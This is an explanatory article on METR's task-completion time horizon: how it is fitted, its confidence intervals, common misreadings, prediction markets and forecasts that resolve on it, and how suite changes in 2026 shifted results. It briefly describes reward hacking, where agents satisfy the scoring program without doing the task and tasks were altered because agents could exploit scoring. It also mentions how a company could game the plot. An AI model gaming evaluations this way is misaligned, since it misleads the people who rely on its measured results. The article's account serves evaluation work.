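# METR's task-completion time horizon as a target for AI coding forecasts

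## What does METR's time horizon measure, and how is it calculated?

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a research non-profit that tests how much AI systems can do without help. Its best-known measurement is the time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when METR predicts that an AI agent will succeed on it at a given rate, usually 50%. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours has, by METR's estimate, a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled professional two hours. An AI agent here is a language model joined to a scaffold, a program that lets the model run commands on a computer and returns the results to it until the model submits an answer or runs out of budget. Most of METR's tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

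Forecasters have adopted METR's time horizon because they can use it to write questions with clear resolution criteria, the written rules that specify the source, threshold and date for deciding the outcome. "Will AI agents be able to do a programmer's job by 2028?" has no such rules, so two honest people could agree on the facts and still answer it differently. There is far less to dispute in "Will METR publish a 50% horizon above 200 hours before 1 January 2028?" However, the horizon is only a measurable proxy for what most people want to forecast, which is real-world autonomy, the share and length of ordinary work that an agent finishes acceptably with no human stepping in.

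Older coding tests were poor proxies for a long-range forecast. They report the percentage of problems solved, so the score stops at 100, and the best models reach the top of each new test sooner than they did the last. Kwa, West and colleagues, who introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (March 2025), named this saturation as the most serious limitation of existing tests. They also wanted to compare models of vastly different ability, such as GPT-2 from 2019 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 2025, but a test hard enough for the later model gives the earlier one zero. The time a human needs to complete a task has no upper limit. It is also measured in a unit people already understand, which is why *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), an analysis of METR's results, describes it as a common currency for very different kinds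 of task. The main alternative is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which pools many tests into one scale. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that this pooling leaves the index without an interpretable unit.

Because the time horizon is expressed in hours, anyone can follow the arithmetic behind a forecast and check it against METR's next release. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives an example in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In January 2026 the longest measured 50% horizon was about five hours, and the past trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra allowed for a possible speed-up and predicted a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. By early March a newer model had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative.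 Whether these hours mean what a reader supposes depends on how METR calculates them.

### From timed tasks to a fitted curve

METR starts from how long tasks take people. For the original task suite, TH1, Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks from three sources. HCAST supplied 97 software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research problems, each of which METR counts as eight hours long. METR wrote the remaining 66, known as SWAA, to measure models from before 2023. Each SWAA task is a single step that takes between one and 30 seconds. One three-second task is to pick out the shell script from a list of four files. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation, and an eight-hour task is to rewrite a trading back-test so that it runs 30 times faster.

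METR timed professionals, whom it calls baseliners, on most of these tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. For tasks without a successful timed attempt, METR uses expert estimates.

The agent then attempts the same tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools. Because a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, METR runs it several times on each task, about eight times in the founding paper and six according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's web page of current figures. A program scores each attempt, and METR converts every score to success or failure. For tasks with a sliding score, the cut-off on HCAST is the target that the human baseliners were trying to reach, and on RE-Bench it is the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. Reviewers also look for reward hacking,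 in which an agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the task, and re-score those runs. The whole process takes at least one or two weeks per model, so a new model may have no published horizon for some time after its release.

At this point METR has, for one agent, a long list of successes and failures, each attached to a human time. Successes thin out as the tasks lengthen. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near certainty on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones:

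P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and b is the slope, which sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Fitting the curve means finding the values of h and b that make the recorded successes and failures most probable. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and the exponential becomes exp(0) = 1, so the formula gives exactly one half and the curve crosses 50% at the horizon.

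Suppose an agent has h = 4 hours and b = 0.6. For a one-hour task, log₂ 4 − log₂ 1 = 2. Multiplying by the slope gives 1.2, and 1 / (1 + exp(−1.2)) is about 0.77, so the agent should succeed on about 77% of attempts at one-hour tasks. A one-hour task is two doublings below the horizon and a 16-hour task is two doublings above it. Because the curve is symmetric around the horizon, the predicted success rate for 16-hour tasks is 100% − 77%, or 23%. The predicted rates are 65% for two-hour tasks and 35% for eight-hour tasks.

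The slope also matters, though the headlines leave it out. If the same agent had a slope of 1.5, its 50% horizon would still be four hours, but it would succeed on 95% of attempts at one-hour tasks and only 5% at 16-hour tasks. An employer with many one-hour jobs would get quite different results from the two agents. The 80% horizon, which METR reads off the same curve, reflects some of this difference. For the gentler slope, it is about 48 minutes.

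Kwa and colleagues adapted the formula from item response theory, the branch of statistics behind many standardised examinations. Examination statisticians usually estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each candidate together from the answers. METR estimates only the agent's ability. It sets each task's difficulty beforehand as the logarithm of the time a human needs, so it can express ability in minutes or hours instead of points on an abstract scale. The reliability of the result therefore depends on the assumption that tasks that take humans longer are also harder for machines.

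The evidence mostly supports that assumption, except in the middle of the range. Across all the models in the founding paper, the logarithm of human time accounted for roughly 80% of the variation in average success between tasks. Nguyen and Fithian later refitted METR's data for 26 models on TH1.1, the enlarged suite of 228 tasks released in January 2026. They let the relation between human time and difficulty curve to fit the data. It was close to straight over most of the range but almost flat between two and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task in this suite is hardly more difficult for an AI agent than a two-minute one. Their curve also predicted held-out results better than the straight-line version. A rise in the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are factors of ten. The fit doesn't use release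 dates, so the growth in horizons over time is an empirical finding, which Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute.

METR also adjusts for tasks that come in families, such as a set of crossword puzzles of different sizes. An agent that can do one task in a family can probably do the others, so if every task counted equally, a large family could shift the horizon based on what is nearly a single skill. METR therefore gives each task a weight of one divided by the square root of its family's size. In a family of nine, each task counts for a third, and the whole family counts as much as three unrelated tasks. This is a compromise between counting every task fully and counting each family as one task, since nine puzzles do provide more information than one. Such choices have begun to matter more as the suite runs short of tasks that the best models fail. METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake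 in the regularisation, a penalty term in the fit, lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less.

### Where the confidence intervals come from

A different set of tasks would have produced a different horizon. METR uses a bootstrap to estimate how much the horizon would vary, repeating the whole calculation on resampled data. In each round, the program draws task families at random with replacement, so some families appear more than once and others drop out. It then draws tasks within each chosen family, and the agent's runs within each chosen task, in the same way. Finally, it fits the curve again and records the horizon. Kwa and colleagues used 10,000 rounds, and the confidence interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

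The three levels, like the weights, account for the fact that some runs are related. Resampling individual runs as if they were unrelated would count eight attempts at one crossword as eight separate pieces of evidence and make the interval far too narrow.

For METR's earlier measurements, the confidence interval typically ran from about half the estimate to about double it, but it has since widened. Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added in December 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR in January 2026, asked readers to take those bounds seriously and said he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The interval extends further above the estimate than below it because the upper bound depends on tasks that the agent fails, and the suite had few long tasks. A bootstrap sample that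 happens to omit several of those failures therefore produces a higher estimate.

Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than the intervals suggest. Tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in difficulty for AI agents, and a sample with many tasks that agents find easy raises every model's horizon together. Kwa and colleagues therefore trusted the slope of the long-run trend more than any single model's horizon. Even so, Kwa thought it made little sense to care whether a new model's horizon is 10% or 20% above the last one's. If a forecasting question sets its threshold that close to the current record, noise will largely determine how it resolves.

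The bootstrap also omits some sources of uncertainty. It treats the human time for each task as exactly known, though that time often rests on a handful of attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, included the uncertainty in human times and found that the intervals widened by only 14%. A larger omission is the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, because the bootstrap only resamples tasks METR has already chosen. The interval therefore doesn't show how well the agent would do on legal research, or on a programming job with an evasive client.

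### Common misreadings

*MIT Technology Review* wrote in November 2026 that people had often misinterpreted METR's chart because its measures are complex, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The hours in a time horizon measure how long tasks take a human. The most common mistake, which comes from the name, is to think that an agent with a 12-hour horizon can work by itself for 12 hours. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, partly because they can often write a program in one go and have less to look up. METR does not publish exact running times, which vary with the provider and the set-up. Kwa describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour an agent can replace with a 50% success rate. A company's announcement that its agent ran unattended for 30 hours is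 therefore no evidence of a 30-hour horizon, because the agent may have spent those hours on something that a person would finish in a few hours.

An agent can complete some tasks longer than its time horizon and fail some shorter ones. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in the founding paper, yet it succeeded at several tasks of more than four hours and failed many shorter ones. The horizon is sometimes mistaken for a ceiling on what an agent can do. *METR Time Horizons*, a page where the research group Epoch AI republishes the figures, describes the result as based on the longest task a model can complete, although the step-by-step method further down the page is correct.

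The 50% is an average success rate over tasks that differ a great deal from one another. METR looked at how GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third of these tasks, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This pattern is between always solving half of the tasks and having an even chance on each one.

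If every attempt at every task had an independent 50% chance of success, a user who could recognise a good answer would raise the success rate from 50% to 75% by running the agent twice. Under the pattern METR found, a second try does not help on a third of the tasks and is unnecessary on another third. If the agent gets the remaining third right half the time, two tries raise the overall rate to only about 58%. Someone deciding what to delegate would gain more from knowing which kind of task they have, which the horizon does not show, than from a second attempt.

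The average also does not extend to work outside the suite. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can automate all jobs. Its tasks are mostly technical, come with clear instructions, and are scored automatically. Each task's length is the time a competent newcomer to the project, such as a freelance contractor, would need, and an employee who knows the code may need far less.

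The last misreading is to add up the lengths of separate tasks. If an agent solves a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row, METR counts that as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could have split the work between them. By a long task, METR means a coherent unit of work that can't be trivially divided. Its example is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

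Cotra thinks this distinction may fail at the top of the scale. Several people can't usefully split up the debugging of a single failing test, but a team can plan a month-long project, divide the work and often finish sooner than one person would. Many projects that take person-months may be bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each. If so, an agent that reliably manages 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on projects of almost any size, given good enough records. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because people on long projects rely on a shared sense of the whole that isn't written down in tickets, and because dividing up a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months. But if the idea is even partly right, going from 100 hours to 1,000 takes less new ability than going from one hour to ten, and a forecaster who treats every factor of ten alike will misjudge long tasks,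 much as Nguyen and Fithian found for short ones.

### Published 50% horizons, 2019 to 2026

The table below gives horizons for selected models, mostly as METR first announced them. The mid-2025 figures come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong thread that recorded the numbers as they appeared. The final row is second-hand, from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which attributes it to the news site The Information. Dates up to 2024 are model release dates, and later ones are when METR posted or reported the result. The task suite changed twice over this period, so small differences between rows mean little.

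| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Suite | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | – | TH1 | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – | TH1.1 | Nguyen and Fithian |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 9 minutes | – | TH1 | Kwa and colleagues |
| o1 | 2024 | 39 minutes | – | TH1 | Kwa and colleagues |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 32 min | – | TH1 | tdo |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1 h 50 min | – | TH1 | tdo |
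| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | – | TH1 | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | TH1 | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | 5.3 h to 66 h | TH1.1 | Cotra |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about one work week | – | TH2 | Faisal |

From GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew by a factor of about 20,000 in seven years. The estimates at the two ends of that span are the least certain. GPT-2 could not operate METR's scaffold, so Kwa and colleagues assigned it a score of zero on every HCAST and RE-Bench task and measured it only on the very short tasks. Kwa has since said that it hardly matters whether GPT-2's true horizon is half a second or three seconds, because the slope over so long a span is much the same. The revised version of the paper that introduced the metric puts o3 at 110 minutes, a fifth more than METR first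 announced, which gives an idea of how much estimates ordinarily vary.

Although the time horizon has no maximum in principle, METR had too few difficult tasks to measure very long horizons reliably. When METR (2026) introduced TH1.1 in January, it said that even the enlarged suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. A month later Claude Opus 4.6 solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours. On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that suite.

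METR responded with TH2, a set of much longer tasks, which *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced on 20 November 2026. The work-week figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from this update. In describing the update, Faisal gives neither an interval nor the success rate for the figure, and notes that most of the human times in TH2 are estimates. The figure is therefore best read as roughly tens of hours, and is a poor basis for settling a close question.

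## Which forecasts and prediction markets resolve on the time horizon?

A forecasting question on the time horizon can ask how long the horizon will be on a fixed date, when a model will reach a fixed length, or how fast the horizon is doubling. Given a starting point, an answer to one implies answers to the others. Manifold's play-money market *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* lists the doubling times its answers imply. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2.28 hours in early August 2025, so a record of 12 hours at the end of August 2026 would mean 2.4 doublings in a little under 13 months, or one every 5.3 months. A record of 24 hours would mean one every 3.7 months. The three kinds of question can still resolve differently on the same data, because their writers chose different rules about which models count and what happens when METR changes its tasks.

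### How long will the horizon be by a given date?

Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* has the shortest terms. The market resolves to the longest 50% horizon, "as measured by METR, for any AI system, by the end of 2026". Traders buy and sell shares in 18 thresholds from 6 to 50 hours, and the price of a share is roughly their probability that the record will pass that threshold. Every threshold passed pays out, so a horizon of 11 hours would resolve the 6-, 8- and 10-hour thresholds to yes. The terms include no rule for a new task suite. They also don't specify whether a model released in December counts if METR measures it in January, which could happen because a measurement takes at least a week or two.

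The August market deals with both problems. It counts models released by 31 August 2026 and gives METR two more months to measure them. Its author expected METR to add harder tasks at some point, so the market follows METR's "headline" result, whichever tasks it is based on. If METR stops publishing a headline figure and its new tests are too different to compare with those of mid-2025, the market may resolve N/A, which cancels the bets.

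An earlier market in the same style, Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by February 2026, per METR?*, resolved on whatever METR was reporting on 30 April for models released by the end of February. Soon after METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, traders put 92% on the answer "8 to 16 hours". A 20% revision in either direction would have kept the estimate within that range. In the August market, the two highest answers, "16 to 24 hours" and "24 hours or more", were both above the 16-hour limit of what METR considered reliable, so anyone choosing between them was betting on a difference that the suite could no longer reliably measure.

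### When will the horizon reach a given length?

Metaculus is a forecasting site whose members enter probabilities instead of trading. In its question *When will an 8 hour, 80% reliability time horizon be achieved*, members forecast the date on which the 80% horizon reaches eight hours "on METR's Autonomy Tasks by a Claude Opus 4 scale model by Anthropic". The word "scale" narrows the question, because a much larger model that reached eight hours might not count. The question is therefore closer to how much developers can get out of a model of a given size than to how good the best model is. The title also doesn't specify a version of the suite, so "Autonomy Tasks" could mean TH1, TH1.1 or TH2.

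Few people have answered the companion questions. One person had forecast the version for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Metaculus opened in June 2025 and will keep open until 2041, with a median of July 2029. Two people had forecast the version for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and Metaculus showed an estimate of July 2027. The two-year gap could reflect different expectations for the two companies, but with only three forecasts it could as easily be chance.

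A much larger group has forecast the same threshold without the restriction on scale. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts, superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) and members of the public from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median expert gave a 50% chance that a model would reach eight hours at 80% success by 2030. The median superforecaster gave the same chance by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037.

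These dates are hard to reconcile with the same experts' short-term forecasts. When the survey opened, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes another 1.2 doublings, so at that pace the horizon would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. For it to take until 2030, growth would have to slow to less than a quarter of that pace. Some experts may expect such a slowdown, but it seems likelier that many of them answered the two questions separately, without checking that their answers were consistent.

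### How fast is the horizon doubling?

The AI 2026 Forecasting Survey has the most detailed resolution rules. AI Digest, which publishes interactive explainers about AI, created it with the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress. Entries closed on 25 January 2026, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The 2025 edition ranked 413 forecasters, and the combined forecast was about right on benchmark scores but too low on AI companies' revenue. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* copies the survey's question and rules, but lets people trade after the survey closes.

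The rules define a frontier model as one that sets a new record for the time horizon at its release. At each such release, the resolver takes all the frontier models of the preceding 12 months, plots the logarithm of their horizons against time in days, and fits a straight line by ordinary least squares, the standard method of making the squared distances from the line as small as possible. The doubling time follows from the slope:

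doubling time = ln 2 / slope

The question resolves to the figure as of 31 December 2026. One trader calculated the figure for the 12 months before Claude Opus 4.6, when seven models set records, and got 3.7 months.

Under this method, the same total progress over a year gives a shorter doubling time if it comes early. Suppose that the record is 5 hours on 1 January and 20 hours on 31 December, and ignore the 2025 models that would also fall in the window. If a model reached 20 hours on 1 July and nothing beat it afterwards, the line would show two doublings in six months, or a doubling time of three months. If the 20-hour model arrived on the last day of the year, the doubling time would be six months. The market on the best horizon in 2026 would settle the same way in both cases. Because the rules call for a new calculation only when a model sets a record, a stall in the second half of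 the year would not change the three-month result.

If METR releases a new suite, the survey uses it provided that it is a "clear successor with comparable difficulty for questions at the same horizon length". An eight-hour task in the new suite must therefore be about as hard as an eight-hour task in the old one. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project makes the final decision. This will be difficult to judge for the TH2 tasks of Kinniment and colleagues, because most of their human times are estimates.

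The survey also sets conditions on the AI systems. Running the system must not cost more than paying a person to do the same work to the same standard. Developers must not generate many answers and use a grading program to choose the best, because human engineers have no such program. If the tasks seem to have been in a model's training data, its score can be adjusted or thrown out. Lifland could therefore exclude a model that METR lists, so a trader who only watches METR's chart may be surprised by the resolution.

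An older market shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Manifold's *Will METR's "50%-task-completion time horizon" SotA double in under 7 months?* gave the horizon 212 days to double from 24 February 2025, the release date of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It accepted results from METR or from a successor organisation using "a demonstrably equivalent methodology". The market's creator first planned to use Claude 3.7 Sonnet's own horizon of 59 minutes as the baseline. A trader objected that this model was well above the trend, so the creator switched to the trend line's value for that day, 40 minutes, which made the target 80 minutes. OpenAI's o3 passed it in April with 92 minutes, less than two months after the start. With the original baseline, the target would have been 118 minutes, and GPT-5 would have been the first model to pass it, in August. Both dates fall within the 212 days, but the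 April date suggests growth about three times as fast as the August date.

### What forecasters expected of 2026, and what happened

At the start of 2026, forecasts of the 50% horizon at the end of the year were close together. Someone informally polled METR's staff in late 2025 and posted the results in the comments on a Manifold market. Twelve people gave a probability that the horizon would pass 16 hours, and ten gave one for 32 hours. The table compares their averages with the market's prices from before METR measured Claude Opus 4.6, and with Cotra's forecast of 14 January.

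| Forecast | Median | Lower mark | Higher mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR staff | – | 68% to pass 16 h | 29% to pass 32 h |
| Manifold traders | just over 20 h | 71% to pass 16 h | 23% to pass 32 h |
| Cotra | 24 h | 80% to pass 15 h | 20% to pass 40 h |

The staff's 68% forecast for a result above 16 hours assumed that METR would still be reporting something like its current metric. They gave only about a 60% chance that the question would resolve unambiguously, because METR had too few tasks longer than eight hours. If that 60% is also the chance that the assumption holds, the probability of an undisputed result was about 41% (0.6 × 0.68) for above 16 hours and about 17% for above 32 hours. The traders' 71% for above 16 hours is conditional in much the same way, because Manifold returns everyone's stake when it cancels a question.

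These forecasts were quickly outdated. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached half of the year-end median, and Cotra wrote that it was no longer very plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress at that pace. Cotra now guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year on the kind of software tasks in METR's suite, if METR could measure it. Cotra thought agents had already passed 100 hours on some very precisely specified jobs, such as writing a C compiler.

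November's figure for GPT-6 Astra, about one work week, lies between the two forecasts. If a work week is 40 hours, the figure matches the top of Cotra's January range and is less than half of the March guess. The record would also have passed 32 hours, which METR's staff and Manifold's traders had each given less than a one-in-three chance. But the figure comes from a different suite, and "about one work week" could fall on either side of the market's thresholds at 36, 40 and 45 hours, which traders had put at 18%, 14% and 9%.

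Traders were less sure about the rate of doubling. An early buyer on Manifold offered to pay 7% for a doubling time under three months, which seemed to require a horizon of about 80 hours by December. After METR measured Claude Opus 4.6, that answer's price rose to 18%. The three answers covering 3 to 4.5 months stood at 17% or 18% each. Faisal, again citing The Information, gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months in METR's November update. This would fall in the middle of the range that traders favoured, though METR may not have used the survey's method, which fits 12 months of record-setting models.

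Manifold's *Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon* mirrors a Metaculus question from the annual forecasting contest of the blog Astral Codex Ten. It resolves yes if METR estimates a time horizon of at least three hours at 80% reliability during 2026, and by mid-April its price was 86%. On 8 May METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. The six-minute margin is well within the noise, but it is enough for a yes because the question depends only on METR's published estimate. The new estimate also brought the record within about 25 minutes of the year-end medians in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, which had not yet closed.

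### How the horizon feeds into dates for automated coding

Some forecasts use the time horizon as an input instead of resolving on it. The best-known come from the AI Futures Project, which in April 2025 published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI companies automate first their coding and then their research during 2027. One of its charts extended METR's trend with a curve that grew faster than exponentially. A commenter in the thread by tdo read that curve as predicting an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes in August 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview's was still under four hours in May 2026. Progress on the scenario's measurable predictions as a whole was also slower than predicted, but by a smaller margin. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated it at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised the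 estimate to about 75%.

The group's later AI Futures Model turns the horizon into a date more explicitly. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model relates METR's horizons to effective compute, the computing power used in training, adjusted upwards for improvements in algorithms. The forecaster chooses the horizon that an Automated Coder would need, and the model calculates the effective compute required. It then simulates the growth of computing power and research until a company reaches that level.

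An error in the horizon therefore becomes an error in the date. In April 2026, when the longest 80% horizon was about 1.5 hours, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thought an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of one year. If a working year is 2,000 hours, that is just over ten doublings away, which would take about three and a half years at four months per doubling and nearly five years at 5.5 months. If the four-month doubling time is right but agents' horizon in real jobs is only a tenth of what METR measures, they need another 3.3 doublings and the date slips by about 13 months. The full model also allows growth to be faster than exponential, which brings the dates forward and makes them depend heavily on how much acceleration the forecaster assumes.

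These inputs and the forecast dates both changed in 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The causes included new models and METR's switch to TH1.1, which showed a faster trend. Kokotajlo shortened the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also cut the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 seemed so impressive, which removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months. That cut was a judgement, since no measurement shows what horizon would let a company do without its programmers.

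By August the group saw this as a serious fault. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that relying on the time horizon had "huge weaknesses". They did not know which horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one did. They kept the time horizon as one of three ways to set the date, alongside AI companies' revenue and coding uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies). They gave uplift the most weight.

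Kokotajlo's figures show the appeal of uplift. The estimate of current uplift was 2, meaning that engineers worked twice as fast, and an Automated Coder would correspond to about 20. The method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially, so it must rise from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, and at five months each the date is about 21 months away, in the spring of 2028. Raising the target from 20 to 32, the full model's median, adds less than four months. The method's weak point is its starting value. Kokotajlo took 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, based on a METR study that METR itself thought was biased downwards, and starting there would more than double the wait, to about 44 months. Lifland and colleagues accepted that the time horizon is easier to measure than uplift.

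Kokotajlo got roughly the same date from all three methods and took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one person supplied the guesses behind all three, and the authors conceded that they might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

The group's forecast of 10 November depends on the horizon even less. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, said that the biggest influence on it was a METR report on the pace of research at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In August the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. All the group's forecasters now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers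 during 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Their simple extrapolations start from research judgement, uplift and the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated, and none starts from the time horizon. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that extrapolations of METR's trend already far exceed what AI does on real research inside OpenAI and Google.

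## What happens to a forecast when METR changes the measurement?

METR changed its measurement repeatedly in 2026. It enlarged the task suite in January, corrected an error in the curve fit in March, declared results above 16 hours unreliable in May and introduced much longer tasks in November. Some published horizons shifted by more than half even though the models had not changed, so a forecaster could judge AI progress correctly and still lose a bet on the time horizon.

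### TH1.1, January 2026

TH1.1 expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 HCAST tasks that were not in the original suite and had since passed METR's quality checks. It dropped 15 tasks and altered 53 others, mostly because the instructions confused people, the scoring program had errors, or agents could easily exploit the scoring. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of the 31.

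METR then recalculated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured on TH1. It left out models that developers had withdrawn, models as old as GPT-2 that would have needed a special scaffold, and models too weak to affect the trend. The table gives the results for seven models, with the lower end of each 95% interval.

| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change | Lower end, TH1 | Lower end, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
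| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% | 2.5 min | 1.6 min |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% | 4.0 min | 1.6 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | +7% | 28 min | 32 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 min | 101 min | +18% | 44 min | 58 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | +29% | 48 min | 74 min |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% | 68 min | 117 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% | 110 min | 170 min |

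Under TH1.1, time horizon estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so the trend became steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ a little in difficulty from the old ones, because it had no rigid criteria for choosing them, and it accepts that TH1.1 measures a slightly different quantity. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a forum post about the release, still treated faster growth as the most important news and took the new rate to suggest a median of three years to artificial general intelligence.

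A change of task suite can easily look like progress, as Manifold's market on the record time horizon at the end of August 2026 shows. The market's list of implied doubling times starts from GPT-5's TH1 horizon, so a 12-hour record implies a doubling every 5.3 months. Starting from GPT-5's TH1.1 horizon of 3.57 hours, the same record implies a doubling every 7.3 months.

METR also replaced Vivaria, the in-house software that ran its tests, with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. To check the effect, it ran five models on the same TH1 tasks under both. With the switch to Inspect, the horizon of o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, while that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. Much of this is chance variation between runs, although GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under Vivaria.

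### The March correction

On 20 February METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours. Eleven days later it cut the figure to 11 hours 59 minutes. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) attributes the error to a penalty in METR's curve fitting that grew with the square of the slope and made the fitted curves slightly too gentle.

If the fitted success curve is too shallow, it overstates a strong model's horizon, because most of the evidence about that model comes from tasks well below its horizon. For an agent that succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks, a slope of 0.6 gives a 50% horizon of 9.9 hours, while a slope of 0.55 gives 11.5 hours. For a weak model, most of the evidence comes from tasks above the horizon, so the same error makes the horizon too short.

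The correction removed a clear error, but it left several defensible ways to fit the curve. The alternatives METR tried lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. In one test, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Under the standard curve, failure on a trivial task is almost impossible, so a few such failures flatten the whole curve. Without them, the curve can fall more steeply and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

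The choice of tasks matters as much. About 15% of TH1.1 is public, including all five of its RE-Bench problems. When METR left out the public tasks, most models' horizons moved by no more than 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is simply good at optimisation problems, which make up several of the suite's long tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post from December 2025, had already warned that one or two extra successes could lengthen a model's horizon significantly, because TH1 had only 14 tasks in the range that then mattered. A company could get those successes by training on more machine-learning and cybersecurity problems, even if it wasn't trying to improve its METR result.

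All these alternatives fall inside the published interval for Opus 4.6, which runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. But the answer to a question about whether that model would pass a threshold between 7 and 14 hours depended as much on METR's choices as on the model.

### The 16-hour ceiling

TH1.1 ran short of difficult tasks almost immediately. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, described the suite as nearly saturated. In April, METR researcher LawrenceC commented on the forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* that the real horizon of Opus 4.6 was "beyond the ability of METR to accurately measure" with TH1.1.

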